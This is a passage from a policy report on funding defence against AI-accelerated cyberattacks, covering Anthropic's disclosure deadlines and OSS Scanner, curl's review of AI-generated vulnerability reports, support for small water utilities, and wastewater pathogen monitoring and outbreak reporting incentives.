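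Anthropic has nevertheless decided to shorten its deadlines. Its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a target of 30 days for high and critical flaws reported from 1 January 2027, and 45 days for others. If attackers are already using a flaw, the target is seven days. Maintainers who are making progress can ask for 14 more days, and Anthropic will generally wait 30 days after a patch before it publishes the full technical details.

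A shorter deadline makes sense if others will soon find the same flaw, which becomes more likely as similar models spread within months. But if a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch, a maintainer working alone can fix only about two in 30 days. Anthropic has promised to agree on a pace with a project before sending it many reports. This protects the maintainer, but attackers may discover the unreported flaws in the meantime. No deadline removes this conflict, because a shortage of people causes both the long waits and the rushed repairs.

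### Sending reports without a human check

Anthropic responded to the shortage of checkers by launching OSS Scanner on 8 October 2026. The free service scans an open-source project and sends the model's findings to the maintainers without human review. Infobae's *Anthropic ofrece escaneos gratis de seguridad con IA* (2026) explains that maintainers apply by submitting a file that describes the project and an isolated copy of the program with no internet connection. The model can then test suspected flaws without touching a live system. Projects had submitted 116 applications by the announcement.

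Each report explains the suspected flaw and how to reproduce it, and proposes a fix if the model has one. Because the report may be wrong, the 90-day publication deadline starts running only if Anthropic's normal process later confirms the flaw.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* adds that the service is meant for teams that can already keep up with the confirmed serious reports they receive. Maintainers can specify how to rate severity and which inputs to treat as potentially hostile, and they can pause the reports. Anthropic accepts only established projects that matter to infrastructure or to users' security.

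Google has offered a comparable free service, OSS-Fuzz, since 2016. It tests programs by fuzzing, so each finding comes with a crash as evidence. Engadget's *Anthropic now offers a free vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* points out that both companies have a stake in this work because they rely heavily on open-source code, which is often written by volunteers.

The service removes one stage, but the maintainers must then check each report themselves, which Anthropic's paid firms did before. The maintainers know the program better than the firms and can often judge a report faster, especially when it includes a working exploit. Anton Arapov of OpenSSL, another widely used encryption library, told Help Net Security that an attached exploit leaves an engineer little to verify. He found Anthropic's reports, including unedited ones, as good as those from people and sometimes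 better.

### Why the success rates differ

Before the launch, penetration testers reviewed 97 reports that an early version of the scanner had produced on 48 projects. They judged that 85 met Anthropic's criteria for disclosure, 11 were genuine but repeated known issues or other findings, and one was wrong.

curl, a program that moves data across the internet and runs on billions of devices, had a very different experience. On 5 November its maintainers received 45 reports from OSS Scanner in one email. VulnCheck found soon afterwards that they had rejected 19 of the first 34 as vulnerabilities, confirmed six as minor and not yet judged nine. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gave the final count a few days later. curl's lead developer reported that five of the 45 were vulnerabilities, all minor. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs at all, and one had the problem backwards,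 so that the proposed patch would have created the flaw it warned about.

In a third test, ENISA and CERT-EU, which protects the EU's own institutions, used several AI models to review 27 software projects. Maintainers assessed 88 of the suspected issues and confirmed 95% of those as genuine, according to OpenAI, whose models were among those used.

| | Scanner test before launch | curl | ENISA and CERT-EU |
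|---|---|---|---|
| Reports judged | 97 | 45 | 88 |
| Model's severity rating | High or critical | One medium, 44 low | Mixed or unknown |
| Who judged them | Penetration testers | curl's maintainers | Maintainers |
| Real problem of some kind | 96 (99%) | 41 (91%) | 95% |
| Accepted as a security flaw | 85 (88%) | 5 (11%) | Unknown |

The three results are similar on whether the reported problems were real, but they differ on whether those problems were security flaws worth disclosing. Most of the difference comes from severity. The test before launch covered only findings that the model rated high or critical, while the model rated 44 of curl's 45 findings as low. Telling a minor vulnerability from an ordinary bug is a matter of judgement, and curl had recently become stricter about what it counts as a vulnerability.

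The judges also had different knowledge and interests. A penetration tester asks whether a flaw could help an attacker, while a maintainer also knows whether anyone runs the program in the way the attack requires, and has to fix it. Anthropic's criteria for disclosure may be looser than curl's.

curl is an unusually hard case for a scanner, too. Its developers had already run several other AI tools on the code, and those had found the easier flaws. An earlier Mythos scan of curl produced five supposed vulnerabilities, of which the maintainers confirmed one.

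The 95% in the European review covers only the issues that maintainers had assessed, which may not be typical of all the possible issues the models found. OpenAI credits the result to AI working with human experts, which suggests that people screened the reports first. If so, the 95% was achieved with a human check that OSS Scanner leaves out.

For a maintainer, the work per security flaw depends on what share of reports turn out to be security flaws. If judging a report takes two hours, curl's 45 reports would take 90 hours, or 18 hours for every vulnerability found. At the rate in the test before launch, each vulnerability would take a little over two hours. The 36 ordinary bugs have some value, but Stenberg noted that users had never run into problems like these and that some are unlikely to matter in practice. Many of the reports were also far too long. Some of the proposed patches were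 almost exactly right, but more often somebody had to work through the report and write the fix, and eleven of the bugs were still open when Stenberg wrote.

He considers the reports high in quality but thinks they classify bugs as vulnerabilities far too readily, and he may reconsider taking part if the findings stay this trivial. He also thinks that somebody else with a similar model would probably have reported the same flaws if curl had stayed out. Refusing the scanner therefore doesn't spare a project the work, although it may spread the work over a longer time.

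### Where more money would help most

Searching for more flaws would help least, because models already flag about 28 suspected flaws for every one that maintainers patch. A larger backlog of secret flaws protects nobody and gives thieves something valuable to steal.

Paying for more checkers would clear the backlog at the outside firms, but the reports would then wait for maintainers, who were patching about 100 a month no matter how many reports came in. Better checking still helps if it reduces what maintainers have to read. A checker who removes duplicates, corrects the severity and tests the proposed patch saves the maintainer more time than one who only confirms that the bug exists.

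Extra money is therefore most useful for repairing flaws. Maintainers have patched about 12% of the reported flaws. If 55% of owners install a patch within three months, as ENISA's survey suggests, only about 7% of the reported flaws are closed on a typical owner's system by then. Perfect installation would raise that to 12%, while patching half of the reported flaws, with no improvement in installation, would raise it to more than a quarter. This rough calculation counts every flaw equally, and maintainers probably fix the dangerous ones first, so the real gain would be smaller. Some reports also describe bugs that nobody needs to fix urgently.

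Much of the funding so far has come as free model use, which doesn't pay anyone's wages. At the launch of Glasswing, Anthropic offered up to 25 times as much in usage credits as it donated to open-source bodies. In August it added a $35 million fund, also in credits. TNW (2026) reports that the fund will support patching, automated repair methods that other projects can copy, and designs that rule out whole classes of flaw. Credits help with repairs to the extent that models can write patches maintainers trust. Zemlin reports that Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux developer, was sceptical at first but came to think some AI patches "pretty good". curl's experience suggests that most AI patches still need a person who knows the program, and money can pay for that person's time directly.

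Preventing whole classes of flaw would reduce the number of future repairs, but by less than supporters sometimes hope. Stenberg calculated that a programming language that prevents memory errors would have avoided only 14 of the 81 vulnerabilities that curl's developers had confirmed in 2026. The share could be much higher for older programs with more memory errors.

Funders should spend a larger share of their money on installation where updates are slow, because a published patch also shows attackers where the flaw was. Firefox updates itself on most users' machines, so paying for a repair protects people almost at once. A router or car that uses wolfSSL may stay vulnerable for months until its manufacturer ships the repair. For software like wolfSSL, a funder who pays for the patch should also pay the manufacturers' engineers to test it in their products and get it to the owners.

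## Reaching defenders with little money or staff

A funder can pay a router maker's engineers to test a repair, but a small waterworks, rural hospital or town hall often has no engineers, so even a free tool may go unused there. The United States has 152,000 public water systems, which CBS News' *America's water systems are getting hacked amid security gaps* describes as often lacking defences against hackers.

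### Why a free tool goes unused

Suppose a free scanner finds a flaw in a small water utility's programmable logic controller, an industrial computer that runs pumps and valves. To install the fix, the utility may have to stop the controller and the pumps. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic Cyber Mission enlists CrowdStrike, Hitachi to defend grids* that such equipment runs for decades and that operators often can't take it offline, so known flaws can stay open for years. Hospitals have a similar problem with medical devices, because they usually have to wait for the manufacturer to change the software.

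Someone also has to judge whether a scanner's reports are correct. curl's maintainers decided that 40 of the 45 reports from Anthropic's scanner did not describe security flaws, but they know their program well. Many local governments have fewer than five security staff, and some have none, according to SC Media's *Center for Internet Security partners with OpenAI for AI cybersecurity pilot* (2026). Randy Rose of the Center for Internet Security, a nonprofit that helps public bodies defend their networks, told Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* that a town's head of IT may also be the school nurse or the town clerk's grandson.

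Even a free tool needs a contract. A town may want a lawyer to check where its data will go and a council vote to approve the supplier, and a six-month offer can expire before both are done. Large companies wait too. Infobae's *Eléctricas de Estados Unidos usan la IA Mythos de Anthropic* (2026) reports that Duke Energy and other big American power companies spent months asking the government and Anthropic for access to Anthropic's strongest models. They got access in late summer and were still testing the models in November.

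The user bears most of the risk of a mistake. Anthropic caps its liability for its free open-source scanner at $1,000, as Constantin notes. If a utility accepted similar terms and a faulty fix stopped its pumps, the utility would have to cover nearly all of the loss. A scan that finds a flaw also leaves a written record that the utility knew about it. If attackers later use that flaw, customers' lawyers can ask why it was still open, so a manager with no money for repairs has a reason not to scan.

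### Why cheaper attacks reach smaller places

Small organisations used to get some protection from being unattractive targets. Ee and Kraprayoon argue that this "security through obscurity" worked because skilled attackers were scarce, and that it could quickly stop working as AI makes attacks cheaper.

Suppose an attack takes $20,000 worth of a hacker's time and succeeds one time in ten. A criminal breaks even only if a victim would pay $200,000, so he attacks hospital groups and ignores a town that could pay $30,000. If AI cuts the cost to $2,000, the break-even payment falls to $20,000, and the town becomes worth attacking. The hospital group may also suffer more attacks, but it already had a reason to defend itself. The town now has to build its defences from nothing because it had no such reason before.

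Attackers who work for a state don't need a ransom, but they have a limited number of skilled people, and automation lets those people try more targets. Brian Calkin of the Center for Internet Security told Cybersecurity Dive that scanning for weaknesses and automating attacks used to take real skill and time. He called local governments some of the most targeted and least resourced organisations in the country.

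Attackers were already reaching defenders with little money or staff in July 2026. TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted* (2026) describes a campaign against more than 100 American water systems whose programmable logic controllers were reachable from the internet. The attackers changed passwords to lock operators out and changed the controllers' network addresses to disconnect them. Some utilities had to tell customers to boil their water, and some ran their plants by hand for long periods. Reports blamed an Iranian state-backed group, but CISA didn't name anyone. TechRadar doesn't mention AI, and attackers hardly need it for this kind of attack, so the campaign mostly shows how exposed the utilities already were.

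CISA advised taking the controllers off the public internet as soon as possible and published guidance on how to do so (Kovacs, 2026, *CISA*). Disconnecting a controller doesn't require a new AI model or a software patch. But an operator who looks after six pumping stations from one office may depend on that connection and need someone to set up a secure replacement. Many utilities have more trouble finding someone to do this than paying for the equipment.

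### Choosing whom to help first

Ee and Kraprayoon propose a government-backed programme modelled on Operation Warp Speed, the American effort to develop and distribute COVID-19 vaccines. It would choose which defenders to help first, adapt general AI models to their work, and send people to install the resulting tools.

They suggest starting either with companies that already serve many customers, such as cloud providers and firms that run other organisations' security, or with the services where a successful attack would do the most damage, which for civilians are energy, water, transport and communications. They would also consider how long a service takes to recover, since a well-protected power grid may be back within hours while a damaged water plant could take days.

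The grant that prevents the most breaches may not prevent the most harm. Suppose a funder has $1 million. Spending it on a security firm with 2,000 customers might lower each customer's yearly chance of a serious breach by one percentage point, preventing about 20 breaches a year. Giving $20,000 to each of 50 water utilities might lower each utility's chance by ten points, preventing about five. Funding the utilities is better if a breach at a utility does more than four times as much harm as one at an average customer of the firm.

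Choosing which defenders to help first costs little, since it mainly takes analysts' time and CISA already has a list of critical national functions to start from. Deciding whom to leave out is harder. The official American definition of critical infrastructure is a poor guide to priorities because it includes even shopping malls. Distributing tools through security firms also misses utilities too poor to hire one, so a programme that measured its success only by the number of customers reached would leave out many of the weakest.

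### Making a tool that fits the work

A general model can find flaws in code, but a water utility, which doesn't write code, needs to know which devices are on its network, which of them outsiders can reach, and what it can safely change on a working day. Ee and Kraprayoon propose that national laboratories supply digital twins, detailed simulations of real control systems, so that developers can test tools without risking a live plant. Operators would then try the tools and suggest changes, keeping control of important decisions until a tool had proved reliable.

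Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* describes how researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory used Claude to imitate attacks on a simulated water treatment plant in far less time than a human expert would need. This helps a team test its defences faster, but someone still has to fix the weaknesses in the real plant.

The largest example of this step is UPGRADE, a programme for hospitals run by the US agency ARPA-H. Ee and Kraprayoon report that it is spending more than $40 million on tools that find and patch flaws automatically. Device makers, security specialists and hospital IT staff work on it together, and one team is building simulations of entire hospitals. Ee and Kraprayoon recommend similar programmes for water utilities, ports and power grids.

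Three more programmes of that size would cost about $120 million. Development costs don't grow with the number of users, so the cost per user falls as the tools spread. Divided among 50,000 small utilities, $40 million is $800 each. Companies have had little reason to spend it themselves because the customers are many, small and varied. That variety is also the main technical risk, since a tool that works in a simulated plant may not recognise a thirty-year-old controller that a local contractor has modified. Ee and Kraprayoon also suggest that governments promise to buy tools that meet a set standard, but such a promise works only for tools that fit government networks too.

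### Sending people to install it

For the last step, Ee and Kraprayoon suggest sending engineers to work inside the organisations, as the software company Palantir does with its military customers. They also mention a proposal by Kamile Lukosiute of the research centre GovAI for a national service programme to train people for this work. Hiring on the open market would be slower, because utilities compete with banks for the same specialists and training new ones can take years.

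The Community Cyber Resilience Foundation, announced in October 2026, gives an idea of the cost of protecting small utilities (Accenture, 2026). Accenture, a consulting company, started it with Dragos, a security firm for industrial equipment, and the SANS Institute, which trains security staff. They committed about $10 million in money and services to give up to 500 small utilities monitoring software, hardware, installation and training, or about $20,000 each. This first phase covers about 1% of the more than 50,000 utilities that can apply, which are those with less than $100 million in yearly revenue. Reaching all of them at the same price would cost about $1 billion.

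Labour is probably a tighter limit than money. If an engineer spends two weeks at each utility, visiting 50,000 utilities takes about 2,000 years of work. With 500 engineers it would take four years, and only about one utility in eight would be reached in the first six months. Defenders may have a head start of only four to eight months over criminals who use free models, so most small utilities would still be waiting for a visit when it ended. This is the strongest reason to choose carefully whom to help first.

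The application process can also favour better-organised applicants. Accenture says the foundation's initial funding will support services that more than 100 million Americans rely on. If 500 utilities served that many people, they would average more than 200,000 each, far more than a village waterworks serves.

### The delivery routes now in use

AI companies, security firms and governments are trying several ways to reach these defenders, and most of them are too new to have results.

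| Route | Who receives what | Who pays | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's subsidised access | Utilities, local governments, small banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers get its security models, training and support | OpenAI pledged $1 billion | Uses described without numbers |
| OpenAI's pilot with MS-ISAC | A first group of public bodies and water systems gets access, training and hands-on help | OpenAI, under the same initiative | None yet |
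| Anthropic's Critical Infrastructure Defense Program | Existing security suppliers get models, on-site engineers and threat research | Undisclosed | Some partners already fix flaws, but no figures |
| UPGRADE | Hospitals would get automatic patching tools | US government, over $40 million | Still in development |
| CISA's free scanning | Nearly 7,800 infrastructure operators get regular scans of systems that face the internet | US government | CISA claims 40% less exposure within a year |
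| Community Cyber Resilience Foundation | Up to 500 small utilities get software, hardware, installation and training | Its founders, about $10 million | None yet |

OpenAI announced its $1 billion programme on 3 September 2026 and wants recipients to use the money within six months. Eligible organisations still have to apply for access. OpenAI had earlier offered states and utilities $1 million in credits and help after the attacks on water systems. It says teams used that help to find and repair flaws while the water kept running, but it does not say how many utilities or repairs were involved.

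The pledge is also hard to compare with a grant of the same size. Much of it is access to OpenAI's own products, which costs the company less to provide than the price it puts on them, and because the access is "subsidised", recipients may still have to pay part of the bill. As with Anthropic's credits for open-source maintainers, recipients can't use this access to hire an operator or buy a new controller. The participants in a September meeting that OpenAI held for utilities together served more than half of the US population, which suggests that many of them were large companies.

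The pilot with MS-ISAC deals more directly with the shortage of skills. MS-ISAC is a centre through which American states, towns and public utilities share warnings and get help with attacks. The Center for Internet Security (2026), which runs MS-ISAC, announced the pilot on the same day as OpenAI's pledge. Participants would learn to confirm which findings are real, rank them and organise repairs. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* notes that OpenAI hasn't disclosed the size of the first group of participants.

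MS-ISAC reaches fewer places than it used to. StateScoop reports that CISA ended its agreement with the Center for Internet Security in 2025 and moved to grants, free tools and direct help. According to AI Shield Daily (2026), a blog that summarises trade reporting, MS-ISAC lost dozens of states and more than 10,000 local jurisdictions in the following eight months. If these figures are right, the towns that most need help may no longer belong to the organisation that would provide it.

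Anthropic launched a programme on 8 October that supports companies utilities already hire, including Dragos, Rockwell Automation and the consultancy Deloitte, rather than dealing with most utilities directly. Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's new plan to protect critical infrastructure*, reports that these companies will use Anthropic's models and engineers to find and fix weaknesses in their customers' systems. The utility doesn't have to learn a new tool or sign a new contract, and the supplier's staff can judge the findings. This is Ee and Kraprayoon's first method of choosing, and it has the same gap, because a utility that can't afford any of these suppliers gets no help.

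Sabin adds that Anthropic didn't specify who will pay for computing or whether partners get the models free. It is also unclear how partners will test repairs without interrupting service. Johnson's *Anthropic rolls out program for ‘long-term commitment’ to secure critical infrastructure* (2026) quotes the company's admission that critical infrastructure is "hard to defend in many ways that AI cannot fix". Anthropic started a separate $15 million programme for state and local governments in June, according to SamSearch's *Anthropic Unveils $15M Cyber Defense Initiative for State and Local Governments* (2026). Anthropic says it has since offered models and support to more than half of the states.

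CISA's scanning requires the least from its users. An organisation signs up and lists its internet addresses, then CISA scans them from outside and sends regular reports. CISA says participants typically cut their exposure by 40% within a year. That figure has no comparison group, and organisations that sign up are probably more willing to act than those that don't. Still, an outside scan can find the kind of exposed controller that the July attackers used.

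The weakness is that few operators enrol. Not all of the nearly 7,800 enrolled operators are public water systems, but even if they were, they would make up only about 5% of the 152,000. Attackers scan the internet whether or not an operator has enrolled. CISA can also warn some operators who never enrolled, because since 2021 American law has let it require an internet provider to identify the owner of a vulnerable device, but someone still has to read the warning and act on it.

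### How encryption reached small websites

Websites had a similar problem with encryption, which stops others on the network from reading or altering what a visitor sends and receives. An encrypted site needs a certificate. Many small sites went without one because the owner usually had to pay for it and, even when it was free, had to apply for it, install it and remember to renew it.

Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit service that opened to the public in December 2015, made the certificates free and automated the work. A program on the website's server requests a certificate, and Let's Encrypt issues it once the program shows that it controls the site, for example by placing a particular file at a particular address. The certificate lasts 90 days, and the program normally renews it without involving the owner. Hosting companies could also switch encryption on for all their customers at once.

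Browsers also put pressure on site owners to encrypt. In January 2017, Google's Chrome began marking unencrypted pages that asked for passwords or card numbers as "Not secure", and in July 2018 it extended the label to all unencrypted pages. Owners who had seen no reason to encrypt now risked scaring visitors away.

At the start of 2016, about 39% of the pages that Firefox users loaded were encrypted, according to browser data that Let's Encrypt publishes. The share reached 49% a year later and 81% by February 2020. Let's Encrypt doesn't account for all of this growth, since the share was already rising and page loads mostly reflect popular sites, whose owners could afford certificates anyway. Its effect was probably largest among small sites. By 2019, it had more valid certificates in use than all other browser-trusted authorities combined.

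In early 2020 it served about 192 million websites with 13 full-time staff and a yearly budget of about $3.35 million, or less than two cents per site. By comparison, the foundation for small utilities is spending about $20,000 on each utility.

### What defaults can do for a water utility

Most of that difference comes from the kind of work involved. Web servers run a few standard programs, a computer can check who controls a site, and a failed certificate renewal rarely does lasting damage. A water utility's equipment varies, and someone has to visit it. So a service like Let's Encrypt is unlikely to work for a whole water plant, but it could work for parts of the plant's protection.

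One decision by a supplier can protect thousands of customers who would never have attended a course. The July attacks are a good example of where this could help. A manufacturer could ship controllers that refuse connections from the public internet and give each one its own password. A mobile network that connects pumping stations could block outside traffic to them unless the customer asked for it. Cloudflare applied the same principle during the PHP emergency, when it switched on a filter for all its firewall customers.

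Automation also keeps working after it is set up. If owners have to renew a certificate by hand every year and remember nine times in ten, only 59% of them will have made every renewal after five years. If a program renews the certificate every two months and succeeds 99.9% of the time, the share is 97%. Training also fades as people forget what they learned or leave, and a utility with one trained operator loses all of its training when that person takes another job.

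New defaults reach old equipment slowly. If utilities replace their controllers every 20 years, a safer model introduced today would account for only a quarter of them after five years. Owners of the rest need a reason to change. Browser warnings gave website owners one, but water customers get no similar warning about an insecure utility. A regulator or an insurer could provide the reason instead. *What we know so far about the hacking campaign* (Jones, 2026) reports growing support for both stricter oversight and more money for utilities. The American Water Works Association (AWWA, 2026) wants nationwide minimum requirements for cybersecurity but warns that identical rules would suit few utilities. A short list of requirements that every utility can meet, such as keeping controllers off the open internet, would avoid most of that problem.

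Automatic changes can spread a mistake as fast as a repair. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted airports around the world. A water plant's supplier should therefore automate changes that can't stop the pumps, such as blocking outside connections, but update the controllers only when an operator is present.

Some protection will always depend on trained people. When the July attackers locked operators out of their controllers, some utilities kept the water flowing by hand because their staff still knew which valves to turn. A utility that automates everything else has to keep practising manual operation.

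## Sharing the work and the results of threat monitoring

A station that monitors for new diseases mostly protects people who live elsewhere, whereas a firewall at a water utility protects that utility's customers whether or not the next town has one. Because the station is part of a shared warning system, its value depends on where the other stations are and on whether anyone passes on its warnings. A gap in the network can harm everyone, because an outbreak that starts there may reach many countries before a station detects it.

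### What another station adds

Suppose that each of n stations has a chance p of detecting a new virus in the first weeks of an outbreak. If their chances are independent, all of them miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one detects it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.1, a single station detects one outbreak in ten. Five stations detect 41% of outbreaks and twenty detect 88%, so a network of many weak stations can still detect most outbreaks. Each new station adds less than the one before, and the twenty-first would add only about one percentage point.

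Stations in similar cities add even less, because the same travellers pass through all of them. Suppose half of all outbreaks start in region A and half in region B, and a station detects an outbreak in its own region with probability 0.2 and never detects one in the other. Each station still detects 10% of all outbreaks, but twenty stations in region A detect only 49%, and adding more there could not raise that above 50%. Ten stations in each region would detect 89%.

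*Pandemic monitoring with global aircraft-based wastewater surveillance networks* (St-Onge, Davis and colleagues, 2025) simulates a network of 20 airports, including the three busiest in each of WHO's six regions, that test wastewater from arriving planes for a virus like SARS-CoV-2. The model divides the world into more than 3,200 areas linked by flights and commuting. The first detection takes 14 days on average for an outbreak that begins in Geneva and 66 days for one that begins in Kalemie, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. For some places in Central Africa, it takes around 100 days.

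The delay is long where few people fly abroad, and better airport tests would shorten it only a little. In the model, infections double about every 3.4 days, so halving the chance of detecting each infected passenger delays the alarm by only about 3.4 days. St-Onge and colleagues found that 10 to 20 well-placed airports were enough for early warning and that more airports added little. Wherever the outbreak began, a few dozen infected people had typically travelled abroad by the first detection, but the outbreak at home was much larger if it began in a blind spot.

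The simulation assumes that nobody notices the outbreak locally, although doctors would probably recognise a large one within 66 days. The chance of local detection is a reason to spend any additional money on a laboratory near Kalemie rather than on adding a twenty-first airport.

### From sewage to alarm

Most monitoring looks for pathogens on a list. A sequencing station works without a list, so it can also find a pathogen engineered to differ from all the listed ones. Researchers call this pathogen-agnostic monitoring.

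To sample sewage for threats, a machine at a treatment plant usually collects small amounts over 24 hours. One such sample covers hundreds of thousands of people, but sewage is a poor place to look for many respiratory viruses. Nasal swabs are better for finding those viruses but cover fewer people (Kaufman and Rice, 2024, *Simulating Approaches to Metagenomic Pandemic Identification*). Wastewater from planes falls somewhere between the two. According to *New preprint* by SecureBio, a Massachusetts nonprofit that works on biological threats, it comes from fewer people than municipal sewage, but human viruses make up a larger share of its genetic material, perhaps because the tanks are cold, contain disinfectant and lack the microbes that grow in sewers.

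The laboratory then analyses the sample, usually with a PCR test, which is fast and cheap but copies only sequences that its designers chose in advance. Hybrid capture uses short probes to pull out genetic material from a longer list of known viruses. Metagenomic sequencing, which sequencing stations use, reads everything in the sample, but most of the fragments come from bacteria, human cells and other harmless sources.

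Besides close matches and growing sequences, the software can look for odd features, such as a piece of a known virus joined to genetic material that doesn't belong there. Looking for growth doesn't require knowing what the pathogen looks like. In 2021, *A Global Nucleic Acid Observatory for Biodefense and Planetary Health* proposed doing this worldwide. But it takes repeated samples, and changes in the sewage can hide or imitate growth, as *Comparing sampling strategies for early detection of stealth* points out.

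People then have to confirm what the software has flagged. SecureBio (2026) reports that its reviewers were nearly overwhelmed by flagged fragments, so it gave the clear-cut cases to AI models, which reduced the reviewers' work by about 80%. If a sequence still looks dangerous, scientists can test new samples from the same place and design a PCR test to look for it cheaply at many other sites.

The last step in monitoring is to tell someone who can respond. In 2026, SecureBio usually took 14 days to get from collecting a sample to a usable result. Its network's best time was seven days, when a local health partner learned on 16 March of measles in a sample from 9 March. In *Building a three day early warning*, SecureBio announced a $17.2 million grant from the OpenAI Foundation to cut the usual time to three days, mostly through faster transport and automation. If infections double every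 three days, an outbreak is about 13 times smaller when the alarm comes 11 days earlier.

### What it costs to see a rare virus

A virus that few people have makes up a tiny share of the genetic material in sewage, so finding it takes a lot of sequencing. In *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses*, Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues combined sequencing data from earlier wastewater studies with estimates of how many local people had each virus at the time. They then calculated what share of the sequenced fragments would come from a virus that infected 1% of people in a week. For SARS-CoV-2, the share ranged from about one fragment in four million to one in 2.6 billion, depending on the study.

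They then estimated the yearly cost of detecting a new virus at one site before it had infected a given share of the people there. They counted a virus as detected once the laboratory had read 100 of its fragments.

| Type of virus and method | Cost to detect before 1% are infected | Cost to detect before 0.01% are infected |
|---|---|---|
| Norovirus-like, everything sequenced | $52,200 to $141,000 | $141,000 to $5.9 million |
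| SARS-CoV-2-like, everything sequenced | $144,000 to $11.8 million | $2 million to over $1 billion |
| SARS-CoV-2-like, with hybrid capture | $69,100 to $101,000 | $69,100 to $287,000 |

In a city of a million people, 1% is 10,000 infections and 0.01% is 100. Norovirus is cheaper to detect because it spreads through faeces. The ranges are wide because the underlying studies differ, probably in their sewers and laboratory methods, so a new site can't know its costs until it tries monitoring.

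Hybrid capture is by far the cheapest way to find a respiratory virus early, but its probes have to match the virus. They may bind to a close relative of a known virus but miss an unfamiliar one. Grimm and colleagues therefore recommend trying hybrid capture for known viruses and warn that it may reduce sensitivity to unexpected ones.

SecureBio's later estimates were less optimistic. *Updating the NAO Simulator* describes a revised model in which a median of 1.2% of people would already have caught a SARS-CoV-2-like virus at the time of the alarm, up from 0.48%. For a virus like influenza A, the median was 2.5%, and in the worst tenth of simulations at least 14% of people had caught it. SecureBio's monitoring group, then called the Nucleic Acid Observatory (NAO), estimated that flagging such a virus before about 2% of people were infected would typically take three runs a week on one of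 the largest sequencing machines, or about 75 billion pairs of fragments. The new grant should raise SecureBio's weekly volume to 80 billion.

### How large the current programmes are

The American programme is large but mostly looks for known pathogens. *U.S. Genomic Surveillance* (Adalja, Cicero and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) spent about $360 million a year on the programme from 2020 to 2025. This paid for monitoring at airports and sampling at about 1,500 sites, which covered roughly 45% of the population. Most of the money came from emergency funds that are running out. Funding fell to $155 million in 2026, and the president's budget request for 2027 was $70 million.

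The monitoring programmes have often detected disease before doctors reported it. In Houston, wastewater testing found measles before anyone had reported a case. During the COVID-19 pandemic, data on the variants in each area helped officials decide where to send antibody treatments that worked against only some variants.

CDC asks international travellers arriving at airports for anonymous nasal swabs. CDC (2026) reports that more than a million people have volunteered since 2021 and that the programme has collected 2,600 samples of aircraft wastewater. Its scientists published the first two detections of a new influenza strain, H3N2 subclade K, seven days before anyone else. *Strategies for effective pathogen agnostic biosurveillance* adds that the programme found several Omicron variants of SARS-CoV-2 weeks before other American laboratories did. *Leveraging a Strategic Public–Private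 Partnership to Launch an Airport-Based Pathogen Monitoring Program* (Friedman, Morfino and Ernst, 2025) reports that PCR results take one to two days from sampling and full genomes take ten. But CDC first tests aircraft wastewater for chosen pathogens and sequences only the positive samples, so this testing would miss a virus that nobody had thought to test for.

Untargeted sequencing is done on a much smaller scale. The largest public effort is CASPER, a network of university, government and private laboratories that includes SecureBio. *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the United States* (Justen, Rushford et al., 2026) describes 1,206 samples from 27 sites that together serve 13 million people, about 4% of Americans. CASPER reads about a billion pairs of fragments per sample and publishes the data. Its trends match those from PCR tests and clinics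 for several common viruses. It once detected a single measles infection in an area of more than a million people, but SecureBio cautions that nobody knows how many other cases the network missed, so this detection doesn't show its usual sensitivity. Lungfish (2026), an academic project with 30 sites in 11 states, sends its results to local health departments.

Price may no longer be the main obstacle to a national version. Adalja and colleagues report that a Houston programme does untargeted sequencing for as little as $500 a sample. At that price, testing 1,000 sites twice a week would cost about $52 million a year, less than even the reduced budget request. But $52,000 a site is about the lowest of Grimm and colleagues' estimates for catching a norovirus-like virus at 1%, and about a third of their lowest estimate for a virus like SARS-CoV-2. This network would cover many places but might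 detect a respiratory pandemic late. Grimm's *Scaling Pathogen Detection with Metagenomics* proposes spending up to $100 million a year on a federal system.

### Why governments keep quiet

The American programmes can monitor arriving travellers, but the fastest warning usually has to come from the country where an outbreak starts. The International Health Regulations, a treaty binding almost every country, require a government to notify WHO within 24 hours of judging that an event might become an international emergency. They also require other governments to avoid unnecessary travel and trade restrictions. WHO can't punish governments that break either rule.

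In November 2021 scientists in South Africa and Botswana identified the Omicron variant, and South Africa reported it at once. Within days, dozens of governments had banned flights from southern Africa. South Africa's government complained that other countries were punishing it for being good at sequencing. The bans hurt South Africa but did not keep the variant out of Europe, since the Netherlands later found Omicron in samples taken before they began.

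A government might stay silent about an outbreak because it expects to lose less money that way. Suppose that announcing the outbreak would cost it $500 million in lost trade and tourism. If it says nothing and stamps out the outbreak before the news gets out, it loses nothing. If the news does get out, it loses $700 million, because the outbreak has grown and other countries no longer trust it. With a 60% chance that the news gets out, silence costs $420 million on average, which is cheaper than an announcement for that government but not for the rest of the world.

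An offer of more than $80 million in aid would make reporting the better choice, as would a chance above 71% that somebody else finds the outbreak. Airport monitoring abroad can therefore encourage honesty even when it is too slow to stop an outbreak. But a country with few international flights gains little from concealing an outbreak that foreigners would take months to notice anyway, and it may lack the laboratories to detect the outbreak itself. Such a country needs equipment and staff more than incentives to report.

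### Indonesia's H5N1 samples

A government may also report an outbreak but refuse to share the virus. For decades, countries had sent influenza samples free of charge to a network of laboratories coordinated by WHO. The laboratories tracked how the virus was changing and passed suitable strains to vaccine makers.

By early 2007, H5N1 bird flu had killed more people in Indonesia than in any other country, and most of the people known to have caught it there had died. Indonesia's health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, learned that an Australian company was developing a vaccine from an Indonesian strain. Indonesia would have had to buy that vaccine at the market price, and might not have been able to get any, because rich countries had already reserved much of the world's limited production. The government stopped sending virus samples and argued that a country owns the viruses found on its territory.

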